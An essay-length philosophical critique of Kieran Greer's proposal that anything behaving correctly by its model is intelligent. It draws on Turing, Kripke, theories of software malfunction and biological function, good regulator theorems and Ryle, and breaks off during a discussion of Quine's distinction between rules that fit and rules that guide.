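# Does behaving according to a model suffice for intelligence? The case of simple programs, memory devices and robots

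## What does it mean to define intelligence as behaving according to a model?

Kieran Greer's *Is Intelligence Artificial?* (2014) proposes that an entity is intelligent if it "behaves correctly, inside of the model for which it is defined". Greer regards an if-then-else statement as intelligent. This is an instruction in a computer program that selects one of two actions according to its input. For example, a cash machine's program might pay out the money if the number typed in matches the number on file, and otherwise return the card. The statement meets Greer's definition because it always selects the right action unless the hardware fails.

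Definitions of intelligence usually require more than behaving according to a model. Greer starts from a few dictionary entries, whose common elements are learning, reasoning, understanding and using what one has learnt. An if-then-else statement and a memory chip do none of these things, yet both are intelligent by his definition. Either the dictionaries describe only the human form of something far more common, or behaving correctly is not enough to make a thing intelligent.

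### The definition and its history

The if-then-else example is older than the definition. In the early 2000s, A. Schuster of the University of Ulster asked Greer what intelligence was. Greer gave a stock answer about independent behaviour, then added that an if-then-else statement might qualify because it can select the next step by itself, even though the choice is hard-coded. A designer fixes a hard-coded response in advance and experience does not change it, so the cash machine's statement treats a wrong number the same way every time it runs.

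Greer put the paper on the document-sharing site Scribd in early 2013 and on the preprint server arXiv on 5 March 2014. The eleventh arXiv version, of 6 April 2026, has a new title, *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence*, and the journal *Scientific Insights* published a much longer text on 26 May 2026. That text ends with an extended definition that keeps the original wording as its first clause and adds conditions about competition, awareness, effort and adaptation.

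Proposition 1 of the paper gives the original wording of the definition. Proposition 2 extends it to machines by defining artificial intelligence as the creation of the same thing "outside of nature, or artificially". A program is therefore intelligent in the same sense as an animal, and their intelligence differs only in where it comes from.

Proposition 1 is a conformity definition, because it requires only that behaviour conform to a model. A "model" is whatever determines how the entity should behave, and Greer leaves the term very open. He remarks that the phrase about the model is "now the most abstract concept, rather than intelligence itself", and he sees this as a gain because it lets the definition cover any natural object and moves the subject towards mechanical processes. He also allows a model to include circumstances that legitimately change what the entity does, so two entities,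 especially two human beings, would rarely have exactly the same model.

A condition is *sufficient* for intelligence if everything that meets it is intelligent, and *necessary* if everything intelligent meets it. Being a square is sufficient for being a rectangle but not necessary, since many rectangles are not squares. A definition normally has to give a condition that is both. Proposition 1, with its single "if", gives only a sufficient condition, but Greer adds that to be unintelligent is to behave incorrectly by one's model. Together, these claims imply that an entity with a given model is intelligent exactly when it behaves correctly by that model. This leaves no room for things that are neither intelligent nor unintelligent, as most people would consider a doorknob to be.

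Just before he states Proposition 1, Greer writes that intention, or deliberate action, would have to be a further condition of intelligence, and that only living things could meet it. But the proposition does not mention intention. If it did, neither the if-then-else statement nor any other machine in the paper would count as intelligent. Greer seems instead to treat deliberate action as part of the higher standard that people apply to one another. That reading fits his examples, but he does not argue for it.

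### Turing's game and the human standard

The conformity definition appears to be a *behavioural definition*, which judges whether a system is intelligent by what it does, regardless of what goes on inside it. The best-known proposal to judge machines by their behaviour is much older. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think. He declined to answer by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think", since that would settle the question by opinion poll, and replaced the question with a game instead.

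In the first form of Turing's imitation game, an interrogator in another room puts typed questions to a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. In the form now generally known as the Turing test, the interrogator questions a computer and a human being and has to tell them apart.

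Greer's entity only has to behave like the kind of thing it is, while Turing's machine has to behave like a person. Unlike Greer, Turing was also not offering a definition. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, points out that he treated success in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and in a 1952 radio discussion he said that he did not want to give a definition. Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does, much as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He called this objection very strong, but replied only that nobody need worry about it if some machine does in fact play the game well.

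So the Turing test cannot settle whether an if-then-else statement is intelligent. The statement would fail at the first question, but failing the test does not prove that something cannot think. Anyone who denies that the statement is intelligent needs a necessary condition for intelligence that it does not meet, and Turing did not offer one.

Turing's paper contains an if-then-else statement. In explaining how a digital computer works, he gives the example of an instruction to jump to store position 6707 if position 4505 contains a zero, and otherwise to carry straight on. Such instructions let a machine repeat a sequence of steps until some condition holds. He compares them to a notice in the hall that a boy reads every morning, reminding him to ask at the cobbler's for his mother's shoes, and that he is to destroy once he has them. The machine's control unit is built so that instructions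 are always carried out correctly and in the right order. Turing's candidate for thinking is the whole programmed computer that can keep up a conversation about sonnets and chess, and he treats the conditional instruction as a piece of its machinery.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people now use the phrase "Turing test" not only for Turing's game but also for behavioural tests of mind in general, and for purely behavioural conditions that are supposed to be logically sufficient for intelligence. Philosophers disagree about whether any such condition could be sufficient. Shieber's *The Turing test as interactive proof* describes two well-founded but conflicting attitudes. One is the conventional wisdom in philosophy that the test is hopeless as a sufficient condition, because intelligence requires something beyond behaviour. The other is a strong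 sense that if a machine really did pass a full test, only orneriness could stop anyone from calling it "intelligent".

This second attitude supports Greer less than one might expect. Denying intelligence to a machine that has passed a full Turing test seems perverse because the machine has to handle questions that can be about almost anything and that nobody can list beforehand. Choosing correctly between two actions requires no such range. A person can therefore consistently accept behaviour as the measure of intelligence and still hold that the behaviour of an if-then-else statement is far too limited to count.

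### Greer's verdicts on simple systems

Greer calls the if-then-else statement intelligent on the grounds that it can perform one act or another depending on its input. The decision is hard-coded, but Greer still counts it as a decision, made on arbitrary data, that the statement should always get right. "Decision" is a strong word for a processor comparing two values and moving to one place in the program or another. Still, the statement has a small but real ability to respond suitably to whichever input arrives, which the programmer does not know in advance. Proposition 1 does not require this ability, although it is what makes the example at all persuasive. A line of code that prints the word "hello" whatever happens also behaves correctly inside its model, so under Proposition 1 it should be just as intelligent, although it chooses nothing.

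Greer allows that people may call the statement unintelligent if it "decides that it is a human brain". He treats memory devices in the same way. A memory device holds a lot of information and returns it on request, which is useful and even complex work, so he considers it intelligent in the world of storing and retrieving, but not in the world of making a cup of tea. He adds that this would not be a valid description of human intelligence, but he does not hold that against the device, because its model requires nothing more than copying and repeating.

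Greer's example of a machine that answers every question in a Turing test with a random string of words shows how a judgement of intelligence depends on the model. The machine always replies, and nobody tells it what to reply, so its behaviour is independent. Greer still calls it unintelligent, because the test compares it with a human being. If the test were to produce random strings of words, he says, it would probably do very well. The example refutes his own first answer to Schuster, that intelligence is independent behaviour. Turing had already described computers with a random element, which in effect throw a die. He noted that some people credit such machines with free will, though he would not use the phrase himself. An observer cannot normally tell such a machine from one that bases its choices on the digits of pi.

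But the random-word machine behaves the same way under both tests, even though it counts as unintelligent under one and intelligent under the other. The conformity definition makes intelligence a property of a machine paired with a model, whereas most views make it a property of the machine, or at least of the machine and its abilities. One machine can be paired with many models at once.

Greer's ant example relies on how people use the word "stupid". He concedes that few people would call a single ant intelligent, but says they would readily call it stupid if it began to carry the eggs out of the nest. People also call other kinds of object stupid, and from this he infers that they already credit such things with some form of intelligence. The inference is weak, because people also swear at jammed drawers without concluding that working drawers are intelligent. The example does show that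 observers know how an ant ought to behave and notice when one goes wrong, which the conformity definition requires.

According to Greer, a robot will be *partially* intelligent as a whole, while each of its parts can be *wholly* intelligent by itself. He does not explain how these claims fit together, but an explanation is easy to reconstruct. A motor's model is only to turn by the angle the signal specifies, and the motor can satisfy that model completely. The robot's model is wider, so the robot may fail by setting a cup down beside the table even when its camera delivers sharp pictures and its gripper closes on command. This can happen because the robot's model includes requirements that belong to no single part. Greer suggests that this is probably where the idea of a single mind or consciousness comes in, but he does not develop the suggestion.

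If the degree of intelligence is the share of behaviour that is correct, then the simplest things score highest, so the motor scores higher than the robot, and the if-then-else statement scores higher than the programmer, who makes mistakes. Greer clearly does not want this ranking. He wants a definition that can be used to verify *some* degree of intelligence without measuring how much, and he keeps a separate scale on which human beings stand far above everything else in the paper. At one point he explains that they rank so high because they come from a more complicated model. The scale must therefore measure the richness of the model as well as success in meeting it, and Proposition 1 deals only with success.

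### Why define intelligence this way

Greer argues from the dictionary entries that people learn and reason in order to apply the results, and that application ends in some physical event. Correct learning, reasoning and application therefore result in correct behaviour. He proposes to define intelligence by behaviour because it is a much more general notion than the others and applies even to things with no human traits.

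The argument shows at most that intelligence leads to correct behaviour. It does not follow that whatever behaves correctly is intelligent, as the definition requires. Practice leads to a good tennis serve, but a machine that fires tennis balls accurately has not practised. Similarly, the if-then-else statement behaves correctly without the learning and reasoning that were supposed to produce that behaviour. Any case for the definition has to rest on its advantages.

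One advantage is that behaviour can be observed. People recognise intelligence in an animal from what it does, because they know how that kind of animal typically acts. In a revision from around 2015, Greer says the aim is to put intelligence in terms that people can understand and measure, instead of treating it as a "black box" they can only guess about.

Another is that the standard is no longer human. If intelligence is what a human being would do, he argues, nobody will recognise the many intelligent acts below that level. Proudfoot reviews a similar objection to the Turing test, that it is too narrow because a test for artificial intelligence should not concentrate on the intelligence of one species. Proudfoot replies that this depends on whether "thinking" names something that insects and people share, or whether human beings set the standard for the word, as the metre bar in Paris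 once did for "metre". Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI systems are likely to have a "strange" intelligence, with an unfamiliar pattern of abilities that is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. These arguments count against using human beings as the standard, but they do not show that a single line of code can be intelligent, since one can drop the human standard and still require, say, that an intelligent system cope with many different tasks.

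Greer's remaining motive is materialist. Everything in the universe consists of the same basic ingredients, so if intelligence needs no new or magic ingredient, the concept might apply to all natural objects. But things made of the same ingredients can have different properties. A memory chip and a handful of sand are both largely silicon, though only the chip stores data. Intelligence could depend entirely on how the material is organised, and Greer comes close to agreeing when he writes that the main difference between people and other things is the level of the programming.

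An early version of Greer's paper concedes that the definition does little to advance the argument in practice. Greer imagines someone replying that he knows what an if-then-else statement does, whatever one calls it, and knows that he himself can do more. Greer thinks people really want to find out what they have that other things made of the same stuff do not, and the definition does not tell them. In the revision of around 2015, he adds that the term "probably loses some of its relevance" once the measurement becomes so materialistic, and that one can accept a machine as intelligent, "but not very". The journal version of 2026 repeats the point about relevance. These concessions are large because a word that applies to nearly everything that works distinguishes very little. Most of the interest then lies in the scale of higher and lower intelligence, which Proposition 1 does not address.

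### Whether it is behaviourism

Behaviourism about the mind holds that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. Some readers attribute this view to Turing. Proudfoot sets out two other ways to read him: success in the imitation game may be evidence that a machine reproduces the relevant features of a thinking brain, or a machine may count as thinking because the people who play with it respond to it as a thinker. Greer can take neither position, because he defines intelligence as correct behaviour itself, not as something further that the behaviour is evidence of or something that depends on how people respond to the entity.

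However, Greer denies that he means the definition as behaviourism because, he argues, behaviour can be internal. The early version had trouble with people who think without acting. The journal version addresses this by counting an "internal act" as behaviour alongside a physical one, so a train of thought with only an internal result can also be correct or incorrect.

How far this definition differs from a purely behavioural one depends on what the model specifies. Suppose that two programs return the same answers, but one works them out and the other looks them up. If the model specifies only the answers, both programs are intelligent, and the definition is purely behavioural. If the model also specifies the internal steps, one of the programs may fail, and the definition covers more than outward performance. Greer does not say which kind of model he means. The distinction makes no difference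 for the if-then-else statement, because its only internal step is the comparison, which it also performs correctly.

Nearly every verdict in the paper thus rests on a notion that the paper leaves undefined. Whether the random-word machine is intelligent depends on the test it is set, and Proposition 1 does not specify who sets the test, or whether the model is the designer's plan, the user's purpose or just a description of what the thing regularly does. Even if the model is fixed, behaviour that merely fits a rule differs from behaviour that the rule guides, and Proposition 1 requires only fit. If fit is enough, the definition seems to exclude only things that are broken. Greer is willing to apply it even to a rock, which does what a rock should when it sits on the ground and slowly decays.

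## What is the model, and what makes behaviour correct?

Proposition 1 requires an entity to behave correctly "inside of the model for which it is defined", and "model" could mean at least four different things there. A faulty thermostat shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that a thermostat set to 20 °C sends a signal to the boiler whenever the room is colder than that. An installer has reversed a wire, so the signal now turns the boiler off, and the boiler runs whenever there is no signal. A cold room stays cold, and a warm room gets hotter and hotter. The model could be:

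- A true description of what the thing does. This thermostat heats warm rooms and leaves cold ones alone. It does so without exception, so it behaves correctly.
- A specification, which a designer or user lays down. The manufacturer meant the thermostat to keep the room near 20 °C, so it behaves incorrectly.
- A function or a norm for the kind, such as what hearts are for or how ants normally live. Thermostats are for keeping a temperature steady, so this one behaves incorrectly. Function and specification can also disagree. If a physics teacher had reversed the wire on purpose, to show a class how runaway heating works, the thermostat would do what the teacher specified and still fail as a thermostat.
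- The system's own model of the world. Suppose that the thermostat contains a chip with a stored prediction that the signal will warm the room. In a cold room it sends the signal, which is the right thing to do if the prediction is true. It behaves correctly by its own model, although that model is false.

Greer seems to use "model" in all four ways. He writes that nature provides the model, and that the laws of the universe govern a non-living thing because its model is already hard-wired, which suggests that the model is a description. For his memory chips and robot parts, the obvious model is their designers' specification. He judges animals by how they typically act. He also writes that a self-aware program would have to understand a new model before it could be aware of something new, so this model must be inside the program.

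### The rock and the pumice

If someone throws Greer's rock into a lake, it should sink. If it "decided to float instead", the behaviour would be incorrect, and therefore unintelligent for a rock. Greer suggests one could vaguely credit the rock with having some knowledge of the densities of water and the lake bed, and with deciding to sink.

But pumice, a volcanic rock, contains so many gas bubbles that it floats. Greer answers that people would have to recognise a new type of rock before they could consider floating acceptable, and therefore intelligent.

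This recognition does not change the stone. Pumice floated long before anyone classified rocks, and for the same reason as it does now. "All rocks sink" was a false description, since pumice is a counterexample. If the model is a true description, the pumice was never unintelligent, because it was always true that rocks lighter than water float.

If a lump of granite floated, physicists would look for hidden cavities or an unusual liquid. If they found neither, they would revise the theory of buoyancy rather than conclude that the granite had made a mistake. A description is true only if the thing behaves as described, so nothing can deviate from a true description of itself. An apparent deviation shows that the description was false, and so was not the model. If models are true descriptions, everything always behaves correctly, and by this criterion everything that exists is intelligent.

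Behaviour can be incorrect only if the model works more like a shopping list than a till receipt. When the shopping in the bag doesn't match the list, the shopper has made a mistake, whereas a mismatch with the receipt means the receipt is wrong. Greer treats the rock's model as a list when he calls the floating rock unintelligent, but as a receipt when he lets the pumice change the model.

Elsewhere, Greer writes that only self-aware, conscious or sentient entities can override their programming, and that plants and rocks therefore never depart from the behaviour of their kind. It follows that a rock can never be unintelligent, which contradicts the lake example. He could avoid the contradiction by saying that the rock always obeys the laws of nature but may violate people's expectations about rocks. But a rock's intelligence would then depend on what the onlooker knew, so the same piece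 of pumice would be intelligent to a geologist and unintelligent to someone who had never seen pumice.

A statistical description allows for exceptions, since "rocks usually sink" stays true when one floats, but what is usual is often not what is correct. Most sea turtles die before they are adults, and a turtle that survives has not done anything wrong. What is usual also depends on how one classifies the thing, since a floating stone is unusual for a rock but normal for pumice.

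### Correct programs and the trivial specification

Computer science has an exact notion of correct behaviour. Let X be the set of allowed inputs to a program P, and let P(x) be the output that P gives for the input x. (Assume that P always finishes.) A specification S is a set of pairs (x, y) in which y is an acceptable output for x. Then P is correct for S if

(x, P(x)) ∈ S for every x in X.

A specification can allow several outputs for one input. If the task is to find a number whose square is 9, both 3 and −3 are correct. But a program that gives even one unacceptable output is incorrect.

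The formula does not restrict where S comes from, and this makes it easy to satisfy. Let S be the set of pairs that P actually produces:

S = {(x, P(x)) : x ∈ X}.

Suppose a specification S contains the pair (x, P(x)) for every allowed input x to a program P. Then P is correct for S. This is true of every program, even one with bugs, because the proof assumes nothing else about P. We can just as easily make any program incorrect by choosing a specification that contains only pairs P does not produce, so that P fails on every input.

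Consider a routine that is supposed to sort lists of numbers but drops duplicates. Given 3, 1, 3, 2, it returns 1, 2, 3. Whether this is a bug depends on the specification:

| Specification | Acceptable output for 3, 1, 3, 2 | Is the routine correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the numbers in ascending order and keep every copy | 1, 2, 3, 3 | No |
| List each different number once, in ascending order | 1, 2, 3 | Yes |
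| Return any list in ascending order | 1, 2, 3, or 5, 8, or an empty list, and so on | Yes |
| Return whatever this routine returns | 1, 2, 3 | Yes |

Someone who merges several sign-up sheets into one list of membership numbers would want the routine to drop duplicates. That specification contains exactly the same pairs as the trivial one in the last row, but a person can write it without looking at the routine and then use it to check whether the routine works. Writing a specification independently is not enough, though, because anyone could also write "return any list in ascending order" beforehand, and a program that always returned an empty list would be correct for it.

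Greer writes that an if-then-else statement is intelligent "if it behaves exactly as that". This makes the statement its own model, which is the trivial specification. Suppose the programmer of a cash machine types "differs from" instead of "matches", so that the machine pays out to anyone who enters a wrong number. The statement still behaves exactly like the if-then-else statement it is, so it is still intelligent by this standard. The bank would disagree, because its specification does not come from the code.

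### Whether the machine can settle what it is meant to do

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that facts about the machine itself cannot determine the right specification. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out the argument from the transcript of a 1984 lecture. Kripke was attacking functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role, much as a step in a program can be the same step on a mechanical adder and on an electronic one.

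A physical machine that multiplies can't give the product of every pair of numbers, because its memory is finite and it will eventually break down. Suppose "nultiplication" gives the same results as multiplication for numbers below N, and zero otherwise, where N is greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Every answer the machine will ever give fits both operations. We can't show that it is really multiplying by saying that it would give the true product of larger numbers if it never malfunctioned. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and the question is whether the machine is supposed to multiply or nultiply. Kripke concludes that malfunctioning is not a physical property of an object. An object malfunctions only *considered as an implementation of* some program, and it may malfunction as an implementation of one program while working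 perfectly as an implementation of another.

A pocket calculator raises the same problem on a smaller scale. With an eight-digit display, it may show an error for 99,999 × 99,999, because the product has ten digits. We could say that it is meant to multiply and fails on large products, or that it is meant to multiply only when the result fits and show an error otherwise, and succeeds. The circuits are the same in both cases. For ordinary machines, what the designers meant answers the question. If the calculator had fallen from the sky, there would be no designers to ask. Kripke thinks brains are in the same position, unless a god designed them and has told people what they are for.

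Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that a minor and natural elaboration of the standard account of computing avoids the objection without circularity. Another reply, drawing on David Lewis, is that some functions are more natural than others, independently of human interests. A crystal splits along a plane of cleavage even if the jeweller's taps are few and inexact, and a machine's imperfect answers might likewise pick out multiplication as the nearest natural function. Kripke had objected to a related appeal to simplicity on the grounds that nobody had worked out the relevant measure and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Burgess finds the idea of natural distinctions incredible but does not refute it.

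Even a successful reply would not be enough for the conformity definition, because it would establish only which function a machine computes. A machine can compute a perfectly natural function that nobody wanted, as the sorting routine that drops duplicates does. To call that routine incorrect, we have to know what somebody wanted it to do, which is a fact about people.

### Specifications and malfunctioning software

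The philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner accepts that people make something a specification. In his view, the same statement can describe a program or specify it, and it specifies the program if people give it authority, so that any mismatch is the program's fault. This explains how two rows of the table can contain the same pairs although only one is a real requirement. For Greer, it would mean that a program can be incorrect, which should be possible. But people can give or withdraw this authority as they please. A company that discovers the missing duplicates can announce that their absence is a feature. If the new specification counts, the routine becomes intelligent without any change to its code, just as the pumice did when people recognised a new type of rock.

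Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, also judge artefacts by their specification and design, and separate the stages at which a program can go wrong. In one of their examples, the specification is to calculate the factorial of an integer (the factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). The algorithm returns 1 if the input is 0, and otherwise multiplies the input by the factorial of the number below it. A programmer writes this algorithm in a programming language, and a physical computer runs it. The algorithm may fail to meet the specification even if every later stage goes well. If it adds where it should multiply, for instance, the program returns 7 for the input 3.

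Floridi and colleagues say that an artefact *dysfunctions* if it does not do what it is supposed to do, and *misfunctions* if it does its job but also has unwanted side effects. They argue that software can misfunction only in a limited sense and cannot dysfunction at all. A well-designed screwdriver can still have a faulty tip, but a copy of the adding program returns 7 because its code prescribes this, and every other copy will do the same. The mistake is in the design, which the program follows correctly.

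If this is right, it explains why an if-then-else statement seems so reliable. Software cannot depart from its own code unless the hardware fails. But Greer must then decide whether the model is the code or the specification. If it is the code, every program is intelligent, and Proposition 1 is trivial again. If it is the specification, the program that returns 7 is unintelligent although it follows its code perfectly, and nobody could tell this from the program alone.

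de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reject the claim that all software failures come from hardware faults or design errors. They argue that it presupposes that software is self-contained and fixes the behaviour of the machines that run it. Given the complexity of modern software and computers, they consider this untenable. The performance of a digital artefact can vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error, and there is often no single answer to what failed or who could have anticipated it. Greer's remark that an if-then-else statement should always perform its decision correctly fits the picture that they reject. The picture is roughly true of one comparison in one line of code. It is much less plausible for a robot, whose behaviour depends on many programs and devices from different makers, and which may not have any single specification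 to conform to.

### Natural functions

Greer wants to cover the natural world, including animals such as ants, which have no written specification. He therefore needs a standard of correctness that does not depend on a designer, and biological functions are the obvious candidate.

However, Burgess points out that "function" can mean either an activity or a purpose. An artificial heart has the purpose of pumping blood because its inventor intended it to do so. Burgess argues that if the natural heart is a product of evolution, it had no inventor and has no purpose. On this view, a natural function is only a description of what something does, so a heart that stops has not failed at anything.

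Robert Cummins and Ruth Millikan have each tried to say what a natural function is. For Cummins, the function of a part is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to the body's ability to circulate nutrients and oxygen. This account suits Greer's robot well, since one can explain how the robot picks up a cup by saying what the camera, the motors and the gripper each contribute. It even gives a function to some rocks, such as one at the bottom of a dry-stone wall that helps the wall to stand.

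But a function of this kind depends on which capacity somebody has chosen to explain. The same rock might hold up a wall, shelter a lizard or obstruct a plough, and no single model covers all of these. Millikan objects that Cummins cannot explain how a thing can have a function that it does not perform. A heart that has stopped contributes nothing to the circulation, so it is unclear why pumping is still its function. Floridi and colleagues note that the philosopher Paul Davies argued in reply that Millikan's kind of theory explains malfunction no better.

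Millikan bases functions on history. The function of hearts is to pump because earlier hearts pumped, which helped animals survive and leave offspring with hearts. A defective heart has the same ancestry, so pumping remains its function even if it cannot pump. Karen Neander similarly holds that a biological part works properly if it can do "what it was selected for". Burgess would deny that selection creates any purpose, but Millikan and Neander need only a standard that an individual can fail to meet, and the history of a kind can provide one even if nobody intended anything.

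Of all the theories of correctness, this one fits Greer's ant best. An ant that carries the eggs out of the nest for no reason departs from the behaviour that helped earlier ants to reproduce. If the nest is flooding, carrying the eggs out is correct because it helped earlier ants to reproduce. Observers can be wrong about which behaviour is correct, as they were about pumice, but this does not change how the ant should behave.

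The theory would exclude rocks from Greer's definition. Rocks do not reproduce, and selection has not favoured the ones that sink, so on this theory a rock in a lake behaves neither correctly nor incorrectly. Greer clearly intends the definition to admit rocks, though whether that is a defect is a separate question.

History is also an awkward standard for new behaviour. Greer asks of a thing that does more than expected, "Is it an improvement or a mistake?" When a crow discovers a new way to crack nuts, no earlier crow's success explains its behaviour. If correct behaviour is what selection favoured in the past, the discovery does not obviously count as correct, although most people would regard it as a sign of intelligence. Millikan could reply that selection favoured crows that learn, so making discoveries is part of what a crow's brain is for. That standard demands much more than behaving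 as crows always have, and it includes learning, which Proposition 1 leaves out.

### Systems that contain a model

If "model" means the system's own model of the world, some mathematical results may seem to help Greer, because they connect success with having a model. The oldest is the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that responds to events in a system. A thermostat that responds to changes in the outside temperature is an example. Let S be the event, R the response and Z the outcome, which S and R together determine. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible:

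H(Z) = Σ p(z) log (1/p(z)).

Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the possible outcomes. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely events. For two of them, the regulator always brings about the outcome z₁. For the third, it tosses a coin to choose between a response that leads to z₁ and one that leads to z₃. So z₁ has a probability of 5/6 and z₃ of 1/6, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator instead always brings about z₁, the entropy falls to zero.

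The general proof works the same way. If a regulator can respond to the same event in ways that lead to different outcomes, one can lower the entropy by shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more likely. So when the entropy is at its minimum, all the responses the regulator might make to an event must lead to the same outcome. One can then keep one response for each event and discard the others without changing the outcome. The simplest of the best regulators therefore makes exactly one response to each event, which means that R is a function of S. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They admit that some equally successful regulators are not models in this sense, but call these "unnecessarily complex".

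This is a very weak sense of "model". The function may be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens can qualify. Every deterministic program, including a simple if-then-else statement or a program with bugs, also gives exactly one response to each input. "Good" is weak as well. A thermostat that reliably heated a house to 350 °F (177 °C) would be a good regulator because it would have very low entropy, even though it would kill the occupants. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

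Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a different version. They start with an agent, an environment and a "good set" of joint states that count as success. For a thermostat, these might be all the states in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty part of the good set is closed, meaning that the agent and environment never leave it once they are in it.

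The agent's model links each of its internal states to a list of all the environment states that occur together with it in the closed part. An observer can treat this list as what the agent "believes" about its environment. After the agent acts and receives a new sensor reading, its internal state may change, and the list changes accordingly. Because the agent and environment stay in the closed part, the true state of the environment is always on the current list. The lists therefore change as the beliefs of a consistent reasoner would, and every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model.

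Virgo and colleagues point out that the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state and achieves its goal just by being there. The theorem allows an observer to credit it with a belief about its surroundings, but that belief never changes, unlike the beliefs of a detective who eliminates suspects as new clues come in. Greer's rock on the lake bed is like the doorstop.

They also emphasise that the observer supplies the good set, because it concerns what *should* happen and is not a physical property of the system. For a robot, it may come from the designer's specification. For an organism, it may represent a biologist's hypothesis about how the organism evolved. The thermostat with the reversed wire is a bad regulator if the good set is "between 19 and 25 °C", but a good one if the good set is "above 20 °C", provided the room starts warm and the boiler is powerful enough.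 So the theorem cannot determine what counts as correct behaviour, and one has to decide that before applying it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a much stronger notion of model. Their agent lives in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. A world model is an approximation of the probabilities P that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, and then returning to the charger. It need not be perfect, but for every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that one can then work out each P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

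√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if P is 1/2, the goals have up to 101 steps, and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1. It shrinks as the agent becomes more successful or handles longer goals.

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices in a series of bets. Suppose that an action opens a door with a probability of 0.7, and that the agent will try it 100 times. The agent must choose between two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. An agent that chooses well will pick "more than r" when r is small and switch to "at most r" when r reaches 70. An observer can infer from the switch that the probability is about 0.7, without access to the agent's internal workings. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even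 from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot observe everything.

The theorem is a serious reason to think that flexible agents have to know a lot about the world, but it does not support Proposition 1. It starts with an agent that succeeds at many goals and concludes that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, whereas Greer needs to start with behaviour that conforms to a model and conclude that the entity is intelligent. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a similar point about attempts to derive machine consciousness from the good regulator theorem: a model may be necessary for regulation without being sufficient for anything more. The model in Proposition 1 also differs from the theorem's, because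 it sets the standard for the entity's behaviour, while the theorem's model represents the environment and the goals set the standard. Richens and colleagues add that they have proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Correct behaviour does not always require a world model. Richens and colleagues prove this for "myopic" agents, whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action. Even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, we cannot use its choices to put useful limits on the probabilities of the outcomes. To choose the better of two actions, it only has to know which is more likely to work, not how likely. An if-then-else statement needs even less, since it receives no goals and its programmer has already chosen the action for each case.

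## Is a hard-coded program intelligent, or does the credit belong to its designer?

Proposition 1 makes a clock that keeps good time intelligent, because it does what a clock should do. Ryle (1949) argues in *The Concept of Mind* that good performance is not enough: "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them." Nobody calls a well-regulated clock intelligent, or a well-drilled circus seal that performs its tricks flawlessly. People keep that word for whoever is responsible for the performance, such as the clockmaker or the seal's trainer.

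This remark contains two separate objections to Greer. One is that the clock lacks something intelligence requires, and the other is that any intelligence in its behaviour belongs to somebody else. Both apply to an if-then-else statement, which a programmer wrote and which never changes.

Ryle thinks the clock lacks what a careful or skilful person has, which is a readiness to detect and correct lapses, to repeat and improve on successes, and to profit from the example of others. A single success proves little, because a soldier who hits the bull's-eye may have been lucky, and a drunkard may stumble on the one chess move that wrecks his opponent's plan. To find out whether the soldier can shoot, one has to know what else he would do. A marksman would hit the target or come close again if the wind strengthened or the target moved, and he could tell his neighbour what allowance to make for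 the wind.

Ryle also distinguishes drill from training. Drill produces habits, in which each performance copies the one before. A recruit learns to slope arms by repeating the same motions until he could do them in his sleep. Training develops the pupil's judgement, so that earlier performances affect later ones. Soldiers learn to read maps this way, and nobody expects them to do it in their sleep. Similarly, a child who can only recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end has barely begun to learn them. He should also be able to work out how many toes six people have. Ryle describes learning as "becoming prepared for variable calls within certain ranges".

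An if-then-else statement has what Ryle calls a single-track disposition. So does glass, which is brittle if it would break when struck, and that conditional sentence is nearly all there is to know about its brittleness. The pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* was not a tendency to do any one thing, so Jane Austen had to show her acting, speaking and thinking in a thousand situations. The cash machine's statement is even simpler than glass, because its code *is* the conditional sentence that describes its disposition, and there is nothing more to learn about how it would behave.

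### Rules that fit and rules that guide

A defender of Greer could reply that the statement does apply a criterion, because it acts on the result of a comparison.

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, offers a way to test this reply. He imagines that the boys in two Danish schools learn English from different systems of grammar that allow exactly the same sentences, so all the boys end up sounding alike. A system *fits* behavior if it describes it truly, and *guides* behavior if it helps cause it. The law of falling bodies, for example, fits a falling stone without guiding it. Both systems of grammar fit the speech of every boy, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native speakers, most of whom are not guided by any system.

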